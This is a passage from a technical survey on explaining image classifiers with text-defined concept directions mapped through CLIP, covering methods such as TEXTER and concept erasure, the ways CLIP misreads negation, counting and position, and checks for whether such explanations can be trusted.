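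According to that 2024 paper, *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathology Models using Textual Concepts* applies a similar method to medical classifiers. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) compared CounTEX with a newer method on photos from two privacy datasets and found that CounTEX changed many concepts at once and so moved further from the original image. Many small changes are hard to act on, even if together they alter the prediction.

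### TEXTER: separating the evidence from the rest of the image

When a photo contains several objects, concept scores may describe an object other than the one the model predicted. For a photo that a model labels "cat", Moayeri and colleagues' method can return "cushions". TEXTER, the method in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, is designed to isolate the features behind the prediction before translating them into text.

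TEXTER first uses integrated gradients to find the six features that contribute most to the class score. This technique adds up a feature's effect as the features grow from zero to their actual values. With a linear final layer, the result is the feature's value times its class weight. TEXTER then generates an artificial "concept image" that strongly activates those six features, runs it through the target model and maps the result into CLIP's space. The explanation is the three best-matching descriptions from a list of 130 per class, written by two language models, one of which received the photo as input.

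For vision transformers, individual features were too mixed for this to work. Only 11% of a supervised transformer's concept images received the original label. Training a sparse autoencoder on the features and choosing six of its directions instead raised this to 99%. But for a self-supervised ResNet-50, the autoencoder lowered the figure from 79% to 48%.

A correct label shows that the concept image contains evidence for the class, but that evidence may differ from the evidence in the original photo. Despite the 99%, the transformer's scores for all classes on the concept images had an average cosine similarity of only 0.44 with its scores on the original photos.

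TEXTER's explanations matched the concept images better than those from Moayeri and colleagues' method for all five target models. This comparison favours TEXTER, which used the same concept images to choose its words. Moayeri and colleagues' explanations matched the original photos better on every measure and for every model. Neither result shows which method's explanations are closer to the model's reasoning.

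A pixel test gives better evidence. A segmentation model located the image region that matched each explanation, and the test tracked the class score while inserting those regions into a blank image or deleting them from the photo. Higher is better for insertion and lower for deletion:

| Target model | Insertion: random words | Insertion: Text-to-Concept | Insertion: TEXTER | Deletion: random words | Deletion: Text-to-Concept | Deletion: TEXTER |
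|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.482 | 0.481 | 0.490 | 0.300 | 0.308 | 0.280 |
| Self-supervised ResNet-50 | 0.508 | 0.498 | 0.549 | 0.338 | 0.338 | 0.288 |
| Supervised transformer | 0.384 | 0.390 | 0.405 | 0.292 | 0.292 | 0.270 |

This test intervenes on image regions rather than concepts. TEXTER acknowledges that "cat body" and "striped pattern" cover almost the same pixels, so the test can't show which of them mattered. The photos also contained several kinds of object, and the list combined descriptions for all the predicted classes. TEXTER targets the class being explained, while Moayeri and colleagues' method may describe another object. Giving the older method only the descriptions for that class would show how much of TEXTER's advantage comes from the concept images.

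### Proving properties of concept scores

The uses so far all rely on samples of images. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) instead try to prove that a property holds for every feature vector in a region. Their properties compare two concept scores. One example is that whenever the model predicts "truck", the features match "wheels" better than "ears".

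They tested a ResNet-18 with 96.7% accuracy on RIVAL10, using a linear map into CLIP's space with an R² of 0.79. To check a property, a solver looks for a counterexample, a feature vector z that meets three conditions:

- every feature lies between a lower and an upper limit;
- "truck" has the highest class score;
- t_ears · (Gz + b) > t_wheels · (Gz + b), with both text vectors scaled to length 1.

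Cosine similarity would also divide both sides of the last condition by the length of Gz + b, but this length cancels out, so all the conditions are linear. The solver takes at most a few seconds. If it finds no solution, the property holds throughout the region.

The solver usually found a violation. Mangal and colleagues tested only properties that held for over 95% of training images. When they set the limits to the lowest and highest feature values among images classified as trucks, the solver found violations. Using only correctly classified images made the violations smaller, as did splitting the trucks into 11 groups with similar activation patterns. No property failed in two of these groups, but each of those groups contained just one valid feature vector.

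The regions are a likely cause of the failures. If two features always rise and fall together between 0 and 1, the limits still allow one to be 1 while the other is 0, a combination that real images may never produce. With 512 features, such combinations probably make up most of the region. Limits on the main axes of variation would exclude many of them and keep the problem linear.

A proof would also be only as reliable as the map and the text vectors. The modality gap may make one word match almost every image better than another word does, regardless of what the images show, and Mangal and colleagues don't describe subtracting means to correct for this. They did check how often the properties held on test images, and most of those for "truck" held often, except those involving "text". Even a perfect proof would show only that wheels accompany the prediction, not that removing them changes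 it.

When Mangal and colleagues tested one photo of a plane, CLIP recognised the plane but the ResNet-18 predicted "ship". CLIP's text vectors also predicted "ship" when applied to the ResNet's mapped features. They count this as a failure of the two spaces to match. But it is also a small piece of evidence that the map can help explain the ResNet, because the mapped features preserved the ResNet's mistake instead of replacing it with CLIP's correct answer.

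### Erasing concepts

Canizales and colleagues map the features into CLIP's space, erase some concepts, map the result back and check the prediction. They look for minimal sets of concepts that are enough to keep the prediction when all others on the list are erased, and minimal sets whose erasure changes it. For correctly classified ships, keeping "harbour" was enough in some images, while in others erasing "bay" and "countryside" together changed the prediction. "Countryside" had a negative score in these latter images, so erasing it, which sets the score to zero, added some countryside to the features.

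They compared three ways to erase a concept:

| Method | How it erases | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ortho | Makes the smallest change that sets the erased scores to zero and keeps all other scores | Can distort the vector when concepts are similar |
| SPLiCE | Rebuilds the vector from a few concepts, leaving out the erased ones | Loses whatever the rebuilt vector misses |
| LEACE | Learns from labelled data a transformation after which no linear classifier can detect the concept | Slow when many combinations need testing |

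Ortho can distort the image vector. If this vector is (1, 1) and the text vectors are (1, 0) for "boat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "sea", the image's scores are 1 and 1.4. Removing only the part along "boat" gives (0, 1), which lowers the score for "sea" to 0.8. Ortho keeps that score at 1.4 by also raising the second entry to 1.75, which may produce a vector unlike that of any real image.

Ortho also leaves everything outside the listed concepts unchanged. With 300 independent concept vectors in a 512-dimensional space, 212 dimensions remain. "Harbour is enough" therefore means that harbour plus this unnamed remainder is enough. The remainder alone isn't enough, because Canizales and colleagues only used images whose prediction changed when they erased the whole list.

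The target models were CLIP itself, ResNet-18 and VGG19 (an older convolutional network). The tests used RIVAL10 and EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. Each search covered a group of images with the same outcome, such as cars that the ResNet-18 recognised. In each of the four groups in the main results, at least one erasure method needed no more than five sets of concepts to account for every image. Sets of one or two concepts usually applied to more images than larger sets.

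These results cover only the images with that outcome that passed the whole-list test. The number of possible explanations is also very large. For lakes that VGG19 mistook for pasture, one search found an average of more than 10,000 minimal sets per image that kept the prediction. With so many explanations to choose from, it isn't surprising that a few cover most images.

The search for sets that keep a prediction also assumes that restoring an erased concept never changes the prediction away from the original. Canizales and colleagues tested this by restoring up to ten random concepts. The prediction stayed the same in 53% to 99% of checks, depending on the model and group. A set that is enough to keep the prediction on its own may therefore stop being enough when other concepts are restored. They prove that the minimal sets whose erasure changes the prediction don't need this assumption,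 so those sets are safer to report.

The erasure is incomplete. Canizales and colleagues tested it with detectors trained on labelled images to output 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent. For one set of photos, the "horns" detector for the ResNet-18 gave 0.77 on the original features, 0.65 after a round trip through CLIP's space, and 0.42 after they erased "horns" there. They only checked that the score fell. If a prediction stays the same after this kind of erasure, the model may still be using what is left of the concept. The result also depends on the map back from CLIP's space. When they used a mathematical inverse of G instead of a separately fitted map, erasing "wheels" raised the wheels score from 0.93 to 10.6.

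Canizales and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, judge which concepts were relevant to each group. Most explanations were at least partly plausible, but some widely applicable ones were strange, such as "fairy" and "coal" for CLIP's correct predictions of farmland. CLIP had the most plausible explanations, closely followed by ResNet-18, and VGG19 had the least. VGG19 may rely more on misleading cues, but Canizales and colleagues say that the linear map may be responsible. Mapping VGG19's 4,096 features into CLIP's 512 dimensions and back was enough alone to lower its horns score from 0.99 to 0.44. SPLiCE also changed many of VGG19's predictions before erasing anything, so the team left that method out for VGG19.

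A user could tell the two explanations apart using RIVAL10's attribute labels. They could compute directions for the same attributes from labelled images, erase them directly in VGG19's feature space, and check whether the implausible concepts still matter.

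## How text-defined directions go wrong, and checks that reveal it

CLIP's text encoder returns a vector for any string, even random letters, and the map turns each vector into a direction in the target model's space. The user can't tell from the calculation whether that direction is meaningful. For example, Moayeri and colleagues' target models could barely distinguish digits, but the phrase "a photo of the digit seven" would still produce a direction and a sensitivity for every class.

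If the target model doesn't represent a concept, a classifier trained on the model's features for example images will do badly on held-out images, and that low accuracy is a warning. High accuracy is less informative, because a classifier can also do well by detecting something that often appears with the concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) concludes that accuracy alone is an unreliable measure of whether a direction captures its concept.

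Accuracy on the final task is even weaker evidence about the concepts. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) built linear models that classify images from concept scores, using random strings such as "yeoxs" or words from Roman law as the concepts. With either list, accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes was above 85%. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so the classifier can get the information it needs from any sufficiently varied set of scores. When the researchers computed the scores with a non-linear network instead, nonsense concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

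### Where a surprising result can come from

Nicolson and colleagues found that one of the top five sentences for "no finding" in their standard chest X-ray model reported a fractured sternal wire, a wire used to hold the breastbone together after surgery. They suggest three possible causes: the target model may really use unexpected features, the map may be imperfect, or the gradient may be noisy. They could not tell which. The text encoder is another possible cause, because the map carries over any errors in CLIP's embedding of a sentence.

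At the penultimate layer, the gradient is the class weights wₖ, so the choice of image adds no noise. But a large weight can overstate a feature's effect if the feature hardly varies across real images. Suppose two features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01 across real images, and a class has weights (1, 3). The class looks three times as sensitive to the second feature, but a typical change in that feature moves the class score by only 0.03, compared with 1 for the first. To catch this, the user can scale the concept direction to length 1 and multiply its sensitivity by the standard deviation of the features along it. Directions from a map into the joint space are more prone to this problem, because the factor A⁻¹ enlarges their entries where the features hardly vary.

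### Text that CLIP misreads

The evidence is clearest for negation. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether CLIP could pick the correct caption for an image from four options, such as "This image includes A" or "This image does not include B". On one photo collection, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption was affirmative and 3% when it was negative, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP often chose captions that denied the presence of an object in the picture, presumably because they named the object.

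*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports a similar pattern. CLIP's accuracy on negated objects was about 100% minus its accuracy at recognising objects, as it would be if CLIP ignored the negation completely. Alhamoud and colleagues found no improvement from increasing model size from 86 million to 632 million parameters, or from using newer models such as SigLIP.

A direction for "no chest tube" is likely to be close to the direction for "chest tube", and its sensitivity may have the wrong sign. This matters for radiology reports, which often list what the doctor did not find. In Alhamoud and colleagues' test, BiomedCLIP, the model that Nicolson and colleagues used, did 15.8% worse at deciding whether an X-ray showed a condition than at deciding which of two conditions it showed. CONCH, another medical model, did 33.2% worse, although it was built for tissue slides. One of the top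 sentences for "no finding" in Nicolson and colleagues' biased model begins "No discrete solid pulmonary nodule", but the ranking can't show whether BiomedCLIP took the "no" into account.

It is safer to describe the concept affirmatively and look for a negative sensitivity, after subtracting a neutral prompt to correct for the modality gap. Fine-tuning CLIP on captions that contain negation also helps. *Know "No" Better* (2025) reports clear gains from this for the model NegationCLIP. But if fine-tuning changes the image encoder, the user has to refit the map.

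CLIP also handles numbers badly. *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting* (2025) tested several models on images of simple objects, such as magenta circles, and CLIP had the lowest accuracy, at 20.5%. *CountVideoBench* (2026) describes earlier work that traces this weakness to CLIP's training, which barely rewards representing quantity. CLIP's answers also cluster around a few common numbers. Captions are part of the cause. As *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* points out, people tend to count small groups but write "several" or "a group of" for larger ones. A direction for "seven birds" may therefore represent little more than "many birds".

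Position is hard for CLIP too, partly because the text encoder loses information about it. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) measured how much information from a caption's individual words survives in CLIP's final text vector. For single-sentence captions, the vector kept 98% of this information for colours but only 52% for spatial relations. Widening the text encoder from 512 to 768 dimensions did not help.

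CLIP's text and image vectors both contain information about which attribute belongs to which object in combinations such as "a red cube and a blue sphere", but the two encodings don't match. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), a linear classifier identified these pairings from text vectors with over 80% accuracy, however many objects there were. Accuracy from image vectors fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. Yet CLIP's similarity scores between text and images depend little on the pairings. A map fitted only on images can't fix this, because image data alone doesn't show which part of a text vector corresponds to the pairing in an image.

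*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues that training data isn't the only cause of the problem. It lists geometric conditions a joint space must meet to represent attributes, positions and negation correctly, and concludes that even perfect encoders couldn't satisfy them all. If so, a better CLIP model may reduce these errors but won't remove them.

Ambiguous words are easier to deal with. "Bat" has a single vector, which may mix the animal with the sports equipment. Suppose a baseball class has a sensitivity of 1.0 to the sports bat and −0.2 to the animal. An equal mixture of the two vectors gives 0.4, which is wrong for both meanings. More specific wording helps, such as "A photo of a bat used in sports" or "A bat hanging upside down", both examples from *Bridging Lexical Ambiguity and Vision* (2026). *Visual Word Sense Disambiguation with CLIP through Dual-Channel Text Prompting* (2026) automates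 this by generating several short, photo-like prompts for one meaning and averaging their embeddings.

Specialist terms are harder, because the user may not be able to rephrase them in words that CLIP handles well. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) acknowledges that its method, which takes concept labels from CLIP, works best where CLIP performs well. For medical datasets that already have concept labels, it recommends using those labels instead.

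### Associations that belong to CLIP

Even when CLIP reads a text correctly, the user can mistake CLIP's associations for the target model's. A small example shows how. Let CLIP's vectors have two entries, with text A at (1, 0) and text B at (0.6, 0.8). A could be "snow" and B "skis", which overlap because they often appear together in captions. The target model encodes only the first entry, along a unit vector u, and nothing about the second. A perfectly fitted map out of the joint space then gives

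h(A) = u and h(B) = 0.6u

A class with weights 2u has a sensitivity of 2 to snow and 1.2 to skis. If the user scales both directions to length 1, both become u and both sensitivities become 2. Skis then look as important as snow, although the model doesn't distinguish between them. Adding skis to a photo without changing the snow would leave the class score the same.

The example also suggests a way to find such cases, which published studies don't seem to have tried. Remove from B the part it shares with A:

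B − 0.6A = (0, 0.8)

This maps to zero, so the sensitivity to skis disappears. Removing B from A instead leaves (0.64, −0.48), which maps to 0.64u, so snow keeps most of its sensitivity, at 1.28. With a real map, some noise will remain, so it's better not to scale the remainder back to length 1, which would magnify the noise.

CLIP's text vectors can also be close for concepts that people consider distinct. In *CRCE*, Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025) measured a distance of 0.42 between "dog" and "cat" in CLIP's space, but 0.53 between "dog" and "service dog". For vectors of length 1, these distances correspond to cosine similarities of 0.91 and 0.86. Subtracting a mean text vector from all of them doesn't change the distances. Because "dog" and "cat" are so close, a model that recognises dogs but represents nothing specific to cats could appear quite sensitive to "cat".

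### Probe images that don't show the concept

A similar error occurs when the probe images lack the concept, even if the target model represents it well. Suppose the target model encodes both entries of CLIP's vector, but none of the probe images contain skis, so the second entry is the same in all of them. CLIP's score for "skis" still varies because it includes 0.6 times the first entry. The map into the joint space learns to predict this variation, so the direction it gives for "skis" is really a direction for snow.

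Held-out images from the same collection won't reveal the problem. Across those images, the score for "skis" varies only in the part the map has learned, so its R² can be 1. A map out of the joint space is no safer, because if the second entry doesn't vary, the data don't determine where the map should send it. Where the map does send it then depends on the penalty or the random starting values.

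Some studies remove absent concepts in advance. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a version of CLIP for chest X-rays and drops any concept whose cosine similarity is below 0.2 with every training image. That threshold may not suit other joint models, because typical similarities differ between models and depend on the size of the modality gap. A high score also doesn't prove that the concept is present. For example, a very snowy photo without skis could reach the threshold for "skis". It is therefore useful to look at the 20 or so probe images that CLIP scores highest. If none of them shows the concept, the probe set needs other images.

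### Directions that no text can reach

If CLIP's vectors have 512 entries, the matrix H has 512 columns, and every direction Ht is a weighted sum of those columns. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so text-defined directions span at most 512 dimensions and leave at least 1,536 out of reach. Rewording the concepts or adding more doesn't help. Mapping into the joint space has the same limit, because Gᵀt is a weighted sum of the 512 rows of G.

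A ranking can therefore miss a dependence completely. The class weights wₖ are the sum of a part within the reachable dimensions and a part p at right angles to them. Since p · Ht is zero for every text, p has no effect on any sensitivity, leaving aside the constant d. If the model recognises one hospital's X-rays by its scanner's noise pattern and encodes this pattern along p, the ranking will be the same as it would be without p, whatever sentences are used.

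The loss may be smaller than it appears from these numbers. Moayeri and colleagues note that a model's features are often redundant, so they vary mainly along a fairly small number of axes. If 512 dimensions cover most of that variation, little is lost. A user can measure the loss by fitting a linear regression that predicts the class score wₖ · z from CLIP's image vector. If R² on held-out images is 0.7, the linear map from CLIP leaves 30% of the variation in the class score unexplained. This check is a proposal, and published studies of concept directions don't seem to report this R².

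The limit also depends on the models and the method. A ResNet-18 has only 512 features, so there are enough dimensions, although the map can still miss information. A non-linear map can also reach directions outside the 512-dimensional space. But extra dimensions don't help when one word corresponds to several directions in the target model, as Sonthalia and colleagues found for "dirty" in one vision transformer, because a linear map can only give a compromise between them.

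### Checks that need no labelled images

The checks below start with the one that takes the least work. No single check can rule out every kind of error, so the table lists the errors each one can miss.

| Check | What a bad result points to | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with CLIP's scores | A poor map, or features that lack the concept | Misread text, probe images without the concept |
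| Nonsense phrases | A sensitivity no larger than chance | Associations that belong to CLIP |
| Paraphrases and opposites | Misread text | Errors common to every wording |
| Second joint model | A peculiarity of one joint model or its map | Errors that joint models share |
| Untrained or clean target model | A result that comes from CLIP, the map or shared training data | Which related concept explains the difference |
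| Small labelled image set | A direction that doesn't detect the concept | Whether the class depends on the concept |
| Changed images | A class score that doesn't depend on the concept | Side effects of the change |

The correlation check is a version of the per-concept R² used to test the map, which compares mapped scores with CLIP's own on held-out images. If the entries of CLIP's vector are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation in the snow example is 1 for "snow" and 0.6 for "skis". A correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an R² of 0.36, a clear sign that the model doesn't fully represent "skis".

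*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* runs a version of this check. According to the summary in *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025), it removes concepts whose similarity to CLIP's scores on validation images is below 0.45. If similarity were measured by plain correlation, that threshold would keep "skis". A stricter version predicts the score for "skis" from the score for "snow", then tests whether the target model's features can predict the remainder. In the example they can't, so the correlation is zero.

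Each concept needs its own check, even when the concept directions together reproduce CLIP's overall behaviour. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) trains concept directions to reproduce CLIP's classifications while staying close to the text vectors. Giving 100 times as much weight to reproducing the classifications raised accuracy from 69.9% to 70.6%, but unrelated concepts began to appear in the explanations.

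Nonsense phrases show how large a sensitivity can be by chance. The user puts random strings into the same templates as the real concepts and computes their sensitivities for the class. If the sensitivities of 5,000 nonsense phrases are normally distributed, the highest will typically be about 3.7 standard deviations above the average. A real concept that ranks first in a list of 5,000 should therefore have a higher sensitivity than the best of 5,000 nonsense phrases, not just the average one. Unrelated real words are a harder test than random letters, because CLIP has learned something about them.

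Tapli and colleagues used nonsense to judge whole concept lists. For each image, they converted the similarities of the 100 best-matching concepts into probabilities and computed the entropy, which is low when a few concepts dominate and reaches 4.61 when all 100 match equally well. On the ImageNet photos, the average entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. On bird photos, it was 4.31 even for attributes that people had annotated and 4.49 for Roman law, so entropy separates lists less well when the classes are very similar. Entropy also doesn't measure whether an individual direction is good, and nobody seems to have published the nonsense check for class sensitivities.

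Testing paraphrases also takes little effort. If "striped", "with stripes" and "covered in stripes" give sensitivities of 0.9, 0.8 and −0.1 for a class, the user shouldn't report the first figure alone. It is just as useful to test phrases that differ in meaning, which should give clearly different results. Examples are "a patient with a chest tube" and "a patient without a chest tube", "three birds" and "seven birds", or "a red cube and a blue sphere" and the same phrase with the colours swapped. If the results are similar, the words that differ probably had little effect on CLIP's embeddings. Researchers often average over several wordings, but using the disagreement between them to check class sensitivities is a proposal.

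Checking a direction with a second joint model requires another map, but the user can keep the same probe images. Both maps give directions in the target model's feature space, so the user can compare the directions by cosine similarity or compare their rankings for a class. Tapli and colleagues tested four joint models with a ResNet-50 and got concept bottlenecks with accuracies from 85.6% to 90.1%, but they did not test whether the explanations agreed. Agreement would make it less likely that a result comes from a peculiarity of one model, but two models can share a weakness, as SigLIP and CLIP do with negation.

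The method in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* could provide another way to inspect a direction. It takes a vector that a language model with image input computes at a given layer from a word such as "Jupiter", then generates an image whose features point the same way. A recognisable picture shows that text and images correspond at that layer, but an unrecognisable one is inconclusive because the search for an image may have failed. Applying the method to a mapped text vector would be new.

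### Comparing the result with another target model

Running the method on an untrained target model shows how much of a result comes from the method itself. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that if an explanation looks equally convincing for a model with random weights, it can't be describing what the model learned. The user has to refit the map to the untrained model's features, since the old map doesn't match them.

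With completely random weights, a class has no connection to its name, so its top-ranked concepts should look arbitrary. If they don't, there is probably a mistake in the code. A more informative check keeps the random backbone but trains the final layer. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that such a model classifies better than chance, because even random convolutional features preserve some information about the image. "Green" could therefore legitimately rank high for "bullfrog". Concepts are trustworthy if they rank much higher with the fully trained model.

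Randomising only the last few layers isn't enough. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that this leaves some of the network's activity almost unchanged, so explanations from before and after randomisation can look alike even if the explanation method works. No one seems to have published a test of text-defined directions on an untrained model.

Nicolson and colleagues compared a standard model with a biased one, and in the trojan competition they also subtracted a clean model's sensitivities. In their chest X-ray results, a sentence about a fractured sternal wire is in the top five for "no finding" with both models, so a random accident of training is an unlikely cause. BiomedCLIP may misplace the sentence, the two maps may share an error, or both models may have learned the same association from their largely shared training data. Testing an X-ray model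 trained on another hospital's data would help distinguish the last explanation from the other two.

### Checks on images with and without the concept

Mangal and colleagues tested their concepts against the attributes typical of each class in RIVAL10. They counted an attribute as relevant to a class if annotators had marked it in more than 70% of that class's training images. They then paired relevant attributes with irrelevant ones to get 522 comparisons, such as "wheels" versus "wings" for trucks. For each pair, they measured how often the relevant attribute scored higher on test images.

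They ran the test on both CLIP's own image vectors and the ResNet-18's mapped features, which helps locate errors. Comparisons involving "text" often failed for trucks in both cases. The map is unlikely to be the main cause, because CLIP's own vectors don't pass through it. If a comparison held for CLIP but failed for the mapped features, the map or the target model would be the more likely cause.

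A small set of labelled images tests the direction more directly, but the result depends on how the user chooses them. Many researchers look only at the highest-scoring images, which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows is unreliable. For example, a direction named "dog" that responds only to dalmatians would pass because all its top images show dogs, even though it misses most dogs. Adding random images isn't enough either. A correlation computed on top-scoring and random images failed one of the paper's tests, which checks whether a measure detects that a label is too broad. The set of 20 top-scoring and 20 random images in the earlier estimate has the same weakness, so it should also include images of the concept that the user found without using the direction.

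The negative images should resemble the positive ones in everything but the concept. For "skis", both sets should show snowy slopes, but only the positive images should include skis. In the example, the direction would have an AUROC of 0.5 on such images, no better than guessing, even though it would do well on skiing photos mixed with random ones. With 20 images of each kind, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.07, which is precise enough to detect a useless direction but not to choose between two good ones. Moayeri and colleagues' test on 28 attributes is the main published check of this type for mapped text vectors, but they didn't match the negative images to the positive ones in this way.

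To test whether a class depends on the concept, the user has to change the concept in images and see whether the prediction changes. Canizales and colleagues instead change the model's features by erasing concepts in CLIP's space. This intervenes on the model, but it relies on the same text vectors and maps that the user wants to check. These can change predictions even before any concept is erased, as with VGG19. Editing or generating images avoids this problem because the user can then measure the effect without CLIP.

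Suppose the user has pairs of images with and without skis. At the penultimate layer, the average change in the class score is exactly

wₖ · mean(Δz)

where Δz is the difference between the features of the two images in a pair. This number can be compared with the text-based sensitivity, at least in sign and in how it ranks concepts. The average difference is also an example-based direction, so the same images allow a direct comparison of the two directions. In the snow example, it would be zero for skis. If the change in score varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 2, then 100 pairs give a standard error of 0.2, so an average effect of 0.5 would be clearly visible.

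Alhamoud and colleagues used an image generator to create 10,000 pairs of images that differ in whether one object is present, and checked them with an object detector. They used the pairs to test CLIP, but the same images could test any classifier. There is much less published evidence on directions defined from text. Kim, Oh and colleagues edited one photo of a hippopotamus, and Păduraru and colleagues tested three concepts with generated images.

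Each change also needs a control. Adding skis covers part of the picture and may introduce artefacts, and a generator may add snow along with the skis. A suitable control is to add an unrelated object of similar size, such as a bench, and check that the class score changes less than it does with the skis.
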